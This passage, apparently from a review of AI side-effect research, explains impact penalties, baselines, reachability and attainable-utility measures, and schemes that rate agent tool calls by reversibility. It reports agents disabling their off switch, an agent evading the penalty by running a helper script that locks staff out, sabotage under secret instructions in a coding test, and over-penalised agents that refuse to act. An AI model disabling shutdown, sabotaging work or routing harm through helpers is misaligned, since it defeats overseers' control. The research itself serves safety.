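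The experiments used a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing, but no office agent has one. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that even a perfect model can mislead. The simulated agent never acts again, so a robot that starts a jump cannot plan its landing. Likewise, an agent that takes a website offline for a five-minute update would be penalized as if the outage were permanent.

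Rollouts also give the agent no reason to clean up after itself. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. From then on, the vase breaks by default, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with one in which the door never opened, so the agent would close it.

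Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020, posted as Vika) gives a more alarming version. A self-driving car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means hitting the pedestrian. The impact measure already penalised the car for that outcome when it accelerated, and would probably penalise it again for braking. Similarly, an office agent that switches off a firewall to install an update has no incentive to switch the firewall back on.

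Because the stepwise baseline absorbs every past change, a long series of small steps can also take the world far from where it began. Suppose a safeguard blocks any action that departs from the stepwise baseline by more than 2 units. An agent that moves the world 1 unit in the same direction a hundred times never triggers it and leaves the world 100 units from its starting point. A penalty would add up over the hundred steps, but an agent whose reward exceeds the penalty at each step will keep going. Measuring the total change since a fixed earlier date would catch the drift, provided the date stays fixed across restarts. If someone relaunches the calendar agent every morning and the comparison starts afresh, yesterday's changes become part of today's starting state.

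Critics have also found that impact penalties can make an agent inconsistent over time, so that it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* attributes the problem to penalties that are calculated using the best plans available to the agent, rather than to resetting the baseline at every step, which looks like the obvious cause.

### Which changes an agent should undo

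The agent should close the door again, because it opened the door only to get to the shop. It should not put the vase back on the belt, because saving the vase was the purpose of the task. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo both actions, while the stepwise inaction baseline discourages it from undoing either.

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues recommended going back to the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to protect the results that matter. A reward for every step on which the vase is whole would outweigh the gain from breaking it. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to protect the result may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the result's side effects. Second, many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after its work is done has a reason to avoid being switched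 off.

Other proposals try to separate the two kinds of reversal. Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward, so that the new baseline includes the rescued vase, though in the interview she described this sort of fix as "a bit hacky". Lindner and colleagues propose using a map of causes and effects to find everything that follows from reaching the goal, and forbidding the agent to undo any of it. Their method requires an accurate map and a task with a definite goal, and a calendar agent told to "tidy up" doesn't have either one.

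Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, that undoing temporary changes soon afterwards is mostly harmless or useful, but that undoing old ones can do serious harm because people have since made decisions based on them. If the calendar agent moved the team's files in January, moving them back in June would break every link that colleagues had shared since.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

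Both inaction baselines assume that an idle agent is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. Similarly, if a server fails whenever its agent stops tending it, the agent receives no penalty for deleting files that the failure would have destroyed.

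The problem is worst for stepwise inaction, which compares each action with what would happen if the driver let go of the wheel at that step. The inaction baseline usually avoids it, because the car would never have set off and so would not crash. But Lindner and colleagues note that this baseline also fails if the agent takes over from a human while the car is already moving.

A better baseline for the car would be to keep following the road. But somebody has to work out an equivalent baseline for each kind of job, which makes a general penalty much less appealing. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner suggests training a "dumber" agent to do what normally happens and using its behaviour as the baseline.

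The two groups also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe course of action, while Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, good or bad, and use it only to filter out events that the agent did not cause. The winding road is a problem on either view, because a crash is not safe and is also an odd default for a car with a working driver.

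### What counts as doing nothing

A grid world has a special action that does nothing. Krakovna acknowledged on the AXRP podcast that doing nothing is less well defined outside simulations. An agent that makes no tool call may still leave a customer waiting for a reply.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed comparing the world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. They imagine that the signal to start it travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Call the signal getting through X and its failure ¬X. The designer picks millions or billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is then

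R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where V is any possible combination of values for those facts and P is the probability the AI gives it. If the AI's presence makes no combination much more or less likely, its impact is low.

Using probabilities keeps the agent from being penalized for accidents that nobody could predict. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who gets apricots instead of biscuits and so votes for Alice, who narrowly wins. Her win is important, but it should not count as a high impact of the AI's action because the AI could not have foreseen it. It would count if the outcome were compared with one exact alternative history.

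Comparing what actually happens with an average over chance events can give an agent a reason to interfere with accidents it didn't cause. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and knock over a vase. The vase survives in 90% of the baseline, so the person's accident looks like damage, and the agent has a reason to step in. The researchers would rather compare with the specific world in which that person was going to walk in, but they see no clear way to do this outside a simulation. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula should avoid the problem because it uses averages on both sides, and an agent that keeps out of the way leaves the chance at 10%.

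The "never switched on" baseline has a practical problem, which its inventors point out in a footnote. If the signal failed, people would probably try again, and the baseline would soon include a running AI. For an office agent, the realistic alternative is often that somebody else does the job. A 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy comes close to using that alternative as the baseline. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it, her reference point is the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to the human. Under this baseline, a calendar agent would be held responsible for cancelling a client call only if its manager would have kept the call.

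An operator can also abuse the choice by waiting until after the event and picking a baseline in which the damage would have happened anyway. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes pricing agents' actions roughly as an insurer would, fixes the baseline by contract. The contract lists the outside systems that count, such as financial ledgers, databases and security permissions, and defines what not acting would mean for each action. The operator cannot change these terms after seeing the price.

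### Whose normal course of events

Suppose an agent is reorganising the payroll records of a firm that has underpaid its part-time staff for years. The staff are underpaid in the starting state, and if the agent does nothing they will be underpaid next month too. Whichever baseline is used, correcting their pay counts as a change and leaving it alone does not. If the penalty covers what people know, telling the staff they are underpaid also counts as a change. Lindner and colleagues explain that impact penalties rest on the same assumption as inferring people's wishes from how they have left things, but the part-time staff did not arrange the payroll, so its current state does not show what they want.

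One reply is that choosing a baseline does not involve judging what ought to happen. In the discussion under her post, Vika argues that if someone dies while an AI is not deployed, the death is not part of the AI's impact. Whether an agent should act to prevent such harm is then a separate decision. But the penalty still influences that decision, because it is larger for helping than for standing by. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that a single low-impact AI, asked to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, would not do it. To deflect the asteroid, they need an elaborate arrangement of two AIs, each acting as if the other were switched off.

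When things are getting worse on their own, the choice of baseline affects whether the agent has a reason to intervene. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to save a failing disk, for the same reason that it takes the sushi. Both losses count as changes from the starting state, even though someone wants to eat the sushi and nobody wants to lose the disk. With either inaction baseline, the agent isn't penalized for the disk's failure, which would have happened anyway, and it may be penalized for saving the disk.

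Designers can soften this by penalising only losses, not improvements. Krakovna and colleagues found a drawback in a test where an agent could disable its own off switch to ensure it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents using a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but left it alone when the penalty counted any change.

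Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. If so, someone has to decide whose values count. Naiff and Goel suggest a cautious rule that treats an act as high-impact if it has a high impact on any one person. This would protect the member of the calendar team with the hospital appointment, even if nobody else minded open calendars. At the underpaying firm, the employer's loss could keep the penalty high, however many staff stood to gain.

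## Training an agent to limit its impact

The impact penalty also requires a measure of how far the world has moved from the chosen baseline, written as d in the penalised reward. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers tested the main ways of calculating d, mostly on small agents that learned from scratch in simulated worlds. Those experiments still help explain why some measures fail, and in a 2026 experiment researchers adapted one of the measures to agents built on language models.

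### Three measures of change

The simplest measure is unreachability, or how hard it is to get back to the baseline:

d = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

As before, sₜ is the current state, s′ₜ is the baseline, and R(x; y) is the reachability of y from x. Unreachability is 0 if the world is in the baseline state and 1 if the agent can never reach it.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which covers every state the world could be in:

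d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

The sum runs over all possible states s, and |S| is the number of them. Each term is how much harder s is to reach now than from the baseline. If s is easier to reach, the term is 0, so this version counts only losses.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set 𝓡 of auxiliary rewards, which are goals it could pursue but has no instruction to pursue. The attainable utility measure is the average change in how well the agent could do on them:

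d = (1/|𝓡|) · Σ |V_r(s′ₜ) − V_r(sₜ)|

V_r(s) is the highest total of auxiliary reward r that the agent could collect starting from s. The vertical bars mean that gains count as much as losses.

This measure relies on a guess that the same side effect will often interfere with many different goals. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that requires something the machine could make. If an agent stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals, it can probably still pursue the one its designer should have given it, even if that goal is not among them.

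### Two vases

Suppose a room holds two vases and nobody can mend a broken one. The room has four possible states: both whole, only the left one whole, only the right one whole, and both broken. Set γ to 1, so that the number of steps doesn't matter, and take "both whole" as the baseline.

| What the agent has broken | States it can still reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
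| Nothing | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One vase | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both vases | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |

Only relative reachability registers the second vase.

The weight β then determines whether the agent will break a vase to take a shortcut. In the earlier example, each step reduced the reward by 1, and the short path took four steps while the detour took six, so the shortcut gains the agent 2. Suppose the agent receives the penalty once, on arrival. Under relative reachability, breaking a first vase on the shortcut adds a penalty of 0.5β, so the agent takes the detour if β is above 4. If one vase is already broken, breaking the other adds only 0.25β, so the agent avoids it only if β is above 8. Under unreachability, breaking the other vase adds no penalty, so no value of β makes the agent avoid it.

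Relative reachability has a milder form of the same weakness. Each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can reach, so breaking k vases scores 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The tenth vase adds only about 0.001, which does little to deter an agent that has already broken nine. An attainable utility penalty can avoid this. With one auxiliary goal for each of ten vases, each worth 1 while its vase is whole, every broken vase adds 0.1 to the penalty, though this works only because the designer listed the vases.

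### The box and the off switch

Krakovna and colleagues compared the three measures in the Box world, where the agent can push a box either to the right or into a corner, where it stays stuck permanently. The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step, and the corner route was slightly shorter.

Agents with the unreachability penalty pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines, as did agents with no penalty. Neither pushing the box into the corner nor pushing it to the right lets the agent return to its exact starting position, so both receive the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter route. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored close to the best possible result under every baseline. Pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, which is far more states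 than pushing it to the right rules out.

In the off-switch test mentioned earlier, loss-only penalties let agents disable the switch under the inaction baseline. This happens because the switch ends the round in that baseline, leaving the agent unable to reach any states. Disabling the switch makes states easier to reach than in the baseline, so a penalty on any change applies but a penalty on losses alone does not. Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also hold an agent back from improvements that people want.

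The result depends partly on how far ahead the agent compares its options. Turner and colleagues consider a case with one auxiliary reward, which is 1 for every step the agent is on. With a discount factor γ of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so a comparison that looks only one step ahead gives a penalty of 1. If the agent compares disabling the switch with staying idle until shutdown, the penalty is about 250. Their agent without a model of the future used the one-step comparison and disabled the switch.

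The two papers also disagree about the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that every penalty with that baseline kept the agent from disabling the off switch, but in Turner and colleagues' experiment, an agent with that baseline disabled it. The pattern also does not hold in another test world, where shutdown leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the round. Passing one such test is therefore weak evidence of how a real agent would treat its off switch.

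### Attainable utility in SafeLife

The 2019 method, attainable utility preservation, scales the penalty before subtracting it:

r(s, a) − β · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the maximum amount of auxiliary reward i that the agent can still collect if it takes action a in state s. The division makes β mean roughly the same thing in different worlds. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random and were surprised that five were enough to keep the agent from pushing a box into a corner.

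Their worlds had only dozens of states, whereas SafeLife, a test world by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, has billions. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells. Green patterns stand for things it should leave alone, although the reward function doesn't include them. A small disturbance can spread through a whole pattern. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) concluded that impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds like SafeLife.

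Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, took up that challenge. They first had their agent move at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw. They then trained a network to compress each view into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to collect this reward, then 3.9 million steps learning the real task with the penalty, during which β rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one trained with the same standard algorithm but no penalty. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

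| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells in a still world | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells in a still world | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells in a still world with more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

An agent given a cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from the start, caused fewer side effects on the second and third tasks but also earned less reward. This penalty had an advantage because it is nearly the same as the side-effect score when the world doesn't change by itself. On the last task, where the world does change by itself, the agent with the crude penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

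These results are encouraging, but they varied. In another set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half the side effects instead of 28%. Turner and colleagues report that performance depends on which levels are randomly generated. They tested each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on. With more training levels, side effects tended to increase, though they stayed below those of the agent without a penalty.

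It is also unclear why a single auxiliary reward works. In 2019, adding more auxiliary rewards reduced side effects, but in SafeLife, four or eight did worse than one. The researchers suspect that breaking a pattern lowers what an agent can achieve on almost any goal, so one goal is enough to represent the rest. They also note that the penalty shapes only what the agent has learned by the end of training, so the agent can still do serious damage while it is being trained.

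### Keeping later tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method starts from a reason why side effects matter at all, which is that people may want something else from the same surroundings afterwards. Nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. Instead of subtracting a penalty, Krakovna and colleagues add a bonus for staying able to do possible later tasks:

bonus = β · D · Σ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ]

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from the current state. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the experiments, each later task was to reach one particular state, and every state was equally likely to be the goal.

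In the two-vase room, with γ close to 1, the final bonus is about β if both vases are whole, 0.5β if one is, and 0.25β if neither is. The agent loses the same amounts as under relative reachability. The researchers show that the two methods always give the same incentives in worlds without chance if the bonus uses a baseline. To add one, they imagine a second agent that starts the later task from the baseline state, and they replace Nᵢ with the larger of the two agents' step counts. The first agent then gains nothing from tasks that are impossible from the baseline state.

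If the only later task is to return to the starting state, the method reduces to a plain reward for reversibility. This reward was enough in a world where the agent could walk around a vase, but it failed in the Box world and in two puzzles where the agent collects coins from behind boxes. The coins vanish when the agent takes them, so it can never restore the starting state and loses the reward whatever else it does. The agent then permanently pushed every box aside, exactly as an agent without the reward did.

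| World | Side effects per round, reversibility reward | Later tasks, exact calculation | Later tasks, neural-network estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes, two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes, three coins | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

With the estimate, the agent avoided 78% of the side effects in the Box world but only 65% in the largest puzzle, where the exact method could not run.

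### Learning to go back

When a robot learns by trial and error, somebody usually has to put everything back between attempts. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies side by side, one to do the task and one to return things to their starting state. Before the agent acts, the reset policy estimates how well it could recover from the proposed action. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the agent drops the action and starts resetting instead. In the simplest case, a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, so the estimate is the probability that the reset will succeed.

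In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. A simulated robot arm learned to push a puck as well as it did under ordinary training, with half the manual resets. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and learned to run better, because it spent less time lying at the bottom.

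The estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, so Eysenbach and colleagues usually combined 20 networks and stopped the agent if any of them predicted trouble. With a single network, the arm failed to learn the task and still needed many resets. Even with more networks, an agent learns to avoid a danger only after meeting it, or something similar, at least once. That is tolerable when a simulated puck falls on the floor, but with a live database, the first mistake may cause the loss that the safeguard was supposed to prevent. The method also treats all failures as equally bad, so a broken wine glass counts the same as a block pushed out of reach.

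*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) estimates whether a step can be undone without requiring the agent to practise resetting. It trains a network to tell which of two moments in a recording of an agent's behaviour came first. If one state always comes before another, the step between them is probably irreversible. A whole glass always comes before its fragments, for example, whereas an open door may come before or after a closed one. One version of the method penalises the agent for irreversible steps, and another blocks them.

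Inferring irreversibility from the order of events can mislead, because habits also produce a fixed order. If an office agent archives every finished project and nobody ever reopens one, archiving will look irreversible even if one click would undo it. *Learning to Undo* (2025) also criticises the method for judging events within a fixed window of time, which misses changes that take longer to reverse, and for applying a single threshold everywhere, which designers have to retune for each new environment. The paper's own method instead keeps a running estimate of reversibility, penalises an action only when that estimate crosses a threshold, and adds an explicit rollback.

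### Whether the measures scale

The exact version of relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states. An office system with just 20 on-off settings has about a million states and so about a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact version is unworkable beyond grid worlds, and suggest comparing a sample of representative states.

SafeLife is the best answer so far, since one learned auxiliary reward replaced the list of states. But the approximations make the method somewhat less reliable, and a grid of coloured cells is still far simpler than a company's records. The SafeLife agent can create or destroy only the cells next to it, while an office agent can send an email that changes what happens in another building. Turner and colleagues caution that auxiliary values may not reflect such distant effects.

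### Acting through a helper

Attainable utility depends on what the agent itself can achieve, so a penalty based on it can miss harm to other people. Suppose an office agent writes a script, gives it a login with broad permissions and leaves it running. The script locks the staff out of an archive but gives the agent any file it requests. The agent can still do everything it could do before, so the penalty may be close to zero. A stepwise baseline also treats anything the script does later as something that would have happened anyway.

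Inaction rollouts partly answer this objection. If the agent's model predicts what the script will do, the agent is penalized for those effects when it launches the script. However, the penalty covers only effects that change the agent's own ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, and this script preserves that ability. Goals defined by what the staff can do would catch the lockout, but the penalty would be much harder to calculate. Designers can also address part of the problem separately from the penalty, by denying the agent permission to issue logins or start other programs. The grid-world agents could only move in four directions or stay put, so their good scores don't address this objection.

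### Agents that do nothing

Raising the penalty weight β makes an agent more careful, but if β is too high, the agent stops doing its task. In the 2019 experiments, agents never reached the goal when β was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the round and made every auxiliary reward unattainable, so the scaled penalty was 1 and the goal was worth 1 − β. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious when β ended at 0.5, and at higher values it stood still.

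Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high β and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues answer that the useful range may be so narrow that the designer skips it, and a single reduction in β turns an agent that does nothing into one that does damage. This can happen in the two-vase room if the first vase blocks the only way out, so that the agent must break it on either route, and staying put earns 0. The short path breaks both vases and is worth 6 − 0.75β. The detour breaks one and is worth 4 − 0.5β. The agent breaks both vases if β is below 8 and stays put if β is above 8, so no value of β makes the detour the best choice. If reaching point B earned 20 instead of 10, the agent would take the detour for any β between 8 and 28.

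Raising β gradually during training helps with a related problem. Turner and colleagues explain that if the penalty is severe before the agent has learned a careful way to do the task, the agent will avoid the penalty by doing nothing. A gradual increase gives the agent time to adapt, though it can't create a useful range where none exists.

An agent's impact penalty can grow as the agent gets better at prediction. Lindner and colleagues point out that in many real settings a small action changes countless details later on, much as a small disturbance can alter the weather. An agent that foresees those details is penalized for all of them, even for an ordinary action such as walking across a room. Describing the world in less detail reduces the penalty, but the designer may lose control over the level of detail if a capable agent changes how it represents the world.

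### Good and bad changes

A measure of how much has changed does not distinguish between improvement and damage. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. If one reaction releases three tonnes of oxygen and another releases one tonne of poison for the same output, the system will choose the poison. Adjusting β, the weight on the penalty, doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a lower one leaves the preference for poison in place. If the system found a free way to capture carbon dioxide as it worked, the penalty would discourage that too.

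The obvious reply is to put values into the measure. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about and learning those weights from human feedback. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using what it learned from each job as an auxiliary goal in a more ambitious task. The agent would then be reluctant to break vases or make a mess, even though nobody had written a rule against either. Lindner and colleagues accept that attainable utility can include such values, but they consider choosing them well an open problem. A designer who forgets to account for poison in the reward may also leave it out of the auxiliary goals.

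They also suggest, more modestly, using a high penalty as a signal that the agent should ask a person. The measure then only has to detect that a change is large, and the person decides whether it is good.

### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model has no list of states and no ready-made value function, so none of these formulas applies to it directly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of attainable utility but replaces its contents. At each step, the agent has a few candidate actions, each with a score U for usefulness. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, also score every candidate. The penalty for action a is

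Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default, such as deferring to a person. The agent takes the action with the highest U(a) − β · Δ(a). The penalty thus steers the choice between actions and leaves the model's training alone.

The method also adjusts β as the agent works:

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + η · (ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm observed at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the operator will accept, and η sets how fast β adjusts. With α and η both at 0.1, a full violation raises β by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so β stays level on average if one step in ten is a violation. William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, who devised the method, prove that the average harm settles at or below α. The proof assumes that the default action is always harmless and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it.

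They tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical acts such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each watched for one kind of wrongdoing. The results below are averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

| Setting | Violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
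| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target did not reduce the agent's reward, while the strictest eliminated about three-quarters of the extra reward it earned compared with always being cautious, though rewards varied widely between runs. In a coding test where the agent sometimes had secret instructions to sabotage its work, the sabotage rate stayed within four percentage points of each target. With a 5% target, the agent solved 14.3% of the tasks, compared with 29% without restrictions.

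These results don't show that a language model has learned to avoid side effects, because the games measured unethical acts and the coding test measured sabotage, not irreversible changes. The penalty also still ignores whether a change is good or bad, so it penalizes an action for differing from the default even when every overseer rates that action as safer.

The bigger difficulty for irreversible harm is that β rises only after something has gone wrong. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Suppose an agent deletes a live database once in 10,000 steps and does nothing else wrong. That rate is far below a 5% target, so β falls to zero between deletions, and the overseers' objections to the next one have no effect.

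## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

A penalty that rises only after a failure does little to prevent a single disastrous deletion. Operators of deployed agents can instead put a program between the agent and its tools. The program sorts each call by whether anyone could undo it, then lets it run, asks a person to approve it, or blocks it. The need for such programs is growing as agents do more than look things up. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein in which tools that change the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

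### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a scale from R0 to R4 and suggest a policy for each class.

| Class | What can happen afterwards | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | There is nothing to undo | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to a result the user accepts, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget agreed beforehand |
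| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical things also belong here | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes it good, as with disclosed information or destroyed data | Never act alone |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. The class describes what a call does when it works as requested, so it doesn't cover faulty tools. If a call has several effects, the worst one sets the class, and any tool that Waghmare's released program doesn't recognise gets R4. The program is simpler than the table. By default, it asks for approval before any R2, R3 or R4 call and leaves R0 and R1 calls to whatever permission rules the agent's software already has.

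Because reversibility is separate from severity, an R4 action can be trivial and an R2 action can do serious harm.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first, so Waghmare and Sufi set strict conditions for it. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the actor must already have the right to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may provide the record, but it doesn't give anyone the right to restore the earlier state, and it cannot erase what an outsider has already learned.

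The PocketOS deletion met only the first condition, because only Railway could restore its offsite copy and the rental firms' customers had already felt the effects. With that backup, the deletion was R3 at best. An agent that did not know about the backup should have treated the deletion as R4.

### Five calls

Suppose an agent at an online shop is dealing with a complaint about a late parcel.

It begins by reading the order file. This changes nothing, so the call is R0.

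The agent then edits a private file of notes. The edit is R1 if the program has saved a copy, the agent is allowed to overwrite the file, and nobody else reads it. If the program fails to save the copy, the edit goes back to the class it had without one. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, that class was R4, and the edit did not go ahead.

Next, the agent refunds £40. The customer now has the money and probably knows it, which rules out R1. If the shop may charge the same card again, the refund is R2, because the shop has a known remedy with a limited cost. The shop could then let the agent make refunds within a budget of, say, £500 a day. If the shop would have to ask the customer to send the money back, the refund is R3, because recovery depends on another person.

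The agent also gives a colleague access to the customer's record. The scheme puts access changes in R3, not R1, even though the agent could remove the access with one more call. If that person works for the courier instead of the shop, the change may also disclose private details to an outsider, which would make it R4.

Finally, the agent emails the customer. This is R4 because the call is meant to deliver information to someone outside the shop. Deleting the stored message would not change what the customer has read.

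### Arguments and deployment

A tool's name is often not enough to classify a call, because the effect can also depend on the arguments, the values that the agent passes with the call. Each record in the scheme gives a tool a base class for its broadest effect, followed by an ordered list of rules for particular arguments. The first matching rule sets the class. For example, a file-editing tool may have an option that only previews the edit, and a rule can lower calls that use this option to R0. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the base class applies.

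A rule that lowers the class should describe a form known to be safe, rather than check that dangerous words are absent. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. Optional arguments are also easy to overlook. When Waghmare and Sufi reviewed their labels, an AI assistant recommended R0 for a tool that searches a web page because it missed that the tool can write its output to a file.

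An action's class also depends on the deployment. An operator can raise the class, or lower it for anything except disclosure, if it records a reason. To lower an edit to R1 because a copy exists, the operator must declare what the copy covers, how to restore it and how long it will last. The classifier checks for this declaration and for confirmation that the copy was made, but it doesn't make or test the copy. In Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments, whether closing a browser tab lost a draft depended on the browser and the kind of text box.

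Originally, a deletion through Railway's website, with its 48-hour undo window, would have been in class R3, while one through the programming interface would have been in class R4 for anyone who could not count on an offsite copy.

### A ratio for a whole task

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, started from a different problem, which is that users change their minds while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes:

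- *Idempotent* actions leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file that the agent can delete.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can leave things acceptable, such as cancelling a booking for a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions have no affordable remedy, such as a settled payment.

The name of the first class, "idempotent", is confusing because the word usually means that repeating an action has no further effect, and deleting a file is idempotent in that sense.

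If a new instruction conflicts with a compensable action the agent has already taken, someone has to bear the cost of compensation, however good the agent's planning is. If it conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent cannot fully carry it out. Zhai, Li and Wang summarise a task's exposure to these problems with a reversibility ratio:

ρ = (available tools that are idempotent or reversible) / (all available tools)

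An agent with ten tools, eight of them idempotent or reversible, has a ρ of 0.8. An operator can calculate this before the agent starts and raise it by removing tools that are neither. However, the ratio counts tools, not calls. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) · n steps with unavoidable costs, but that assumes the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with one tool for reading and one for sending email has a ρ of 0.5. If it reads 99 files and sends one email, the formula gives at least 50 steps with unavoidable costs, but there is only one.

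They tested the idea by having the model DeepSeek-V3 plan events, arrange travel and publish reports with simulated tools, while a user revised the request partway through. A separate instance of the same model scored the results from 1 to 5. An agent that undid only the work in conflict with the revision scored 3.70 at a ρ of 1, 3.06 at 0.75, 2.84 at 0.5 and 2.92 at 0.25. Most of the drop came with the first few tools whose effects the agent could not exactly undo, and adding more made little difference. Some of the drop was unrelated to undoing, since the score of an agent that knew the revision from the start also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36.

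### A score for each action

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores actions from 0 to 1. It relies on an ontology, here a handwritten catalogue of what each tool does to the records and which other tool, if any, would reverse it. The catalogue uses five relations.

| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| T1: another tool exactly reverses the action | w |
| T2: the action is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if it holds, otherwise 0 |
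| T3: another tool compensates for the action at a loss | w · (1 − loss) |
| T4: the action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5: the action reaches the outside world, for example by email | 0 |

Here w is the catalogue author's confidence in the entry, and the loss is a number from 0 up to 1, also chosen by the author. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR works backwards through the proposed calls, looks for a way to reverse each one, and gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step. It blocks the sequence if the score is below 0.80 or if any step cannot be reversed. A rebooking with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and goes ahead. With a loss of 0.2, it would score 0.76 and be blocked. Adding an email to either sequence brings the score to 0.

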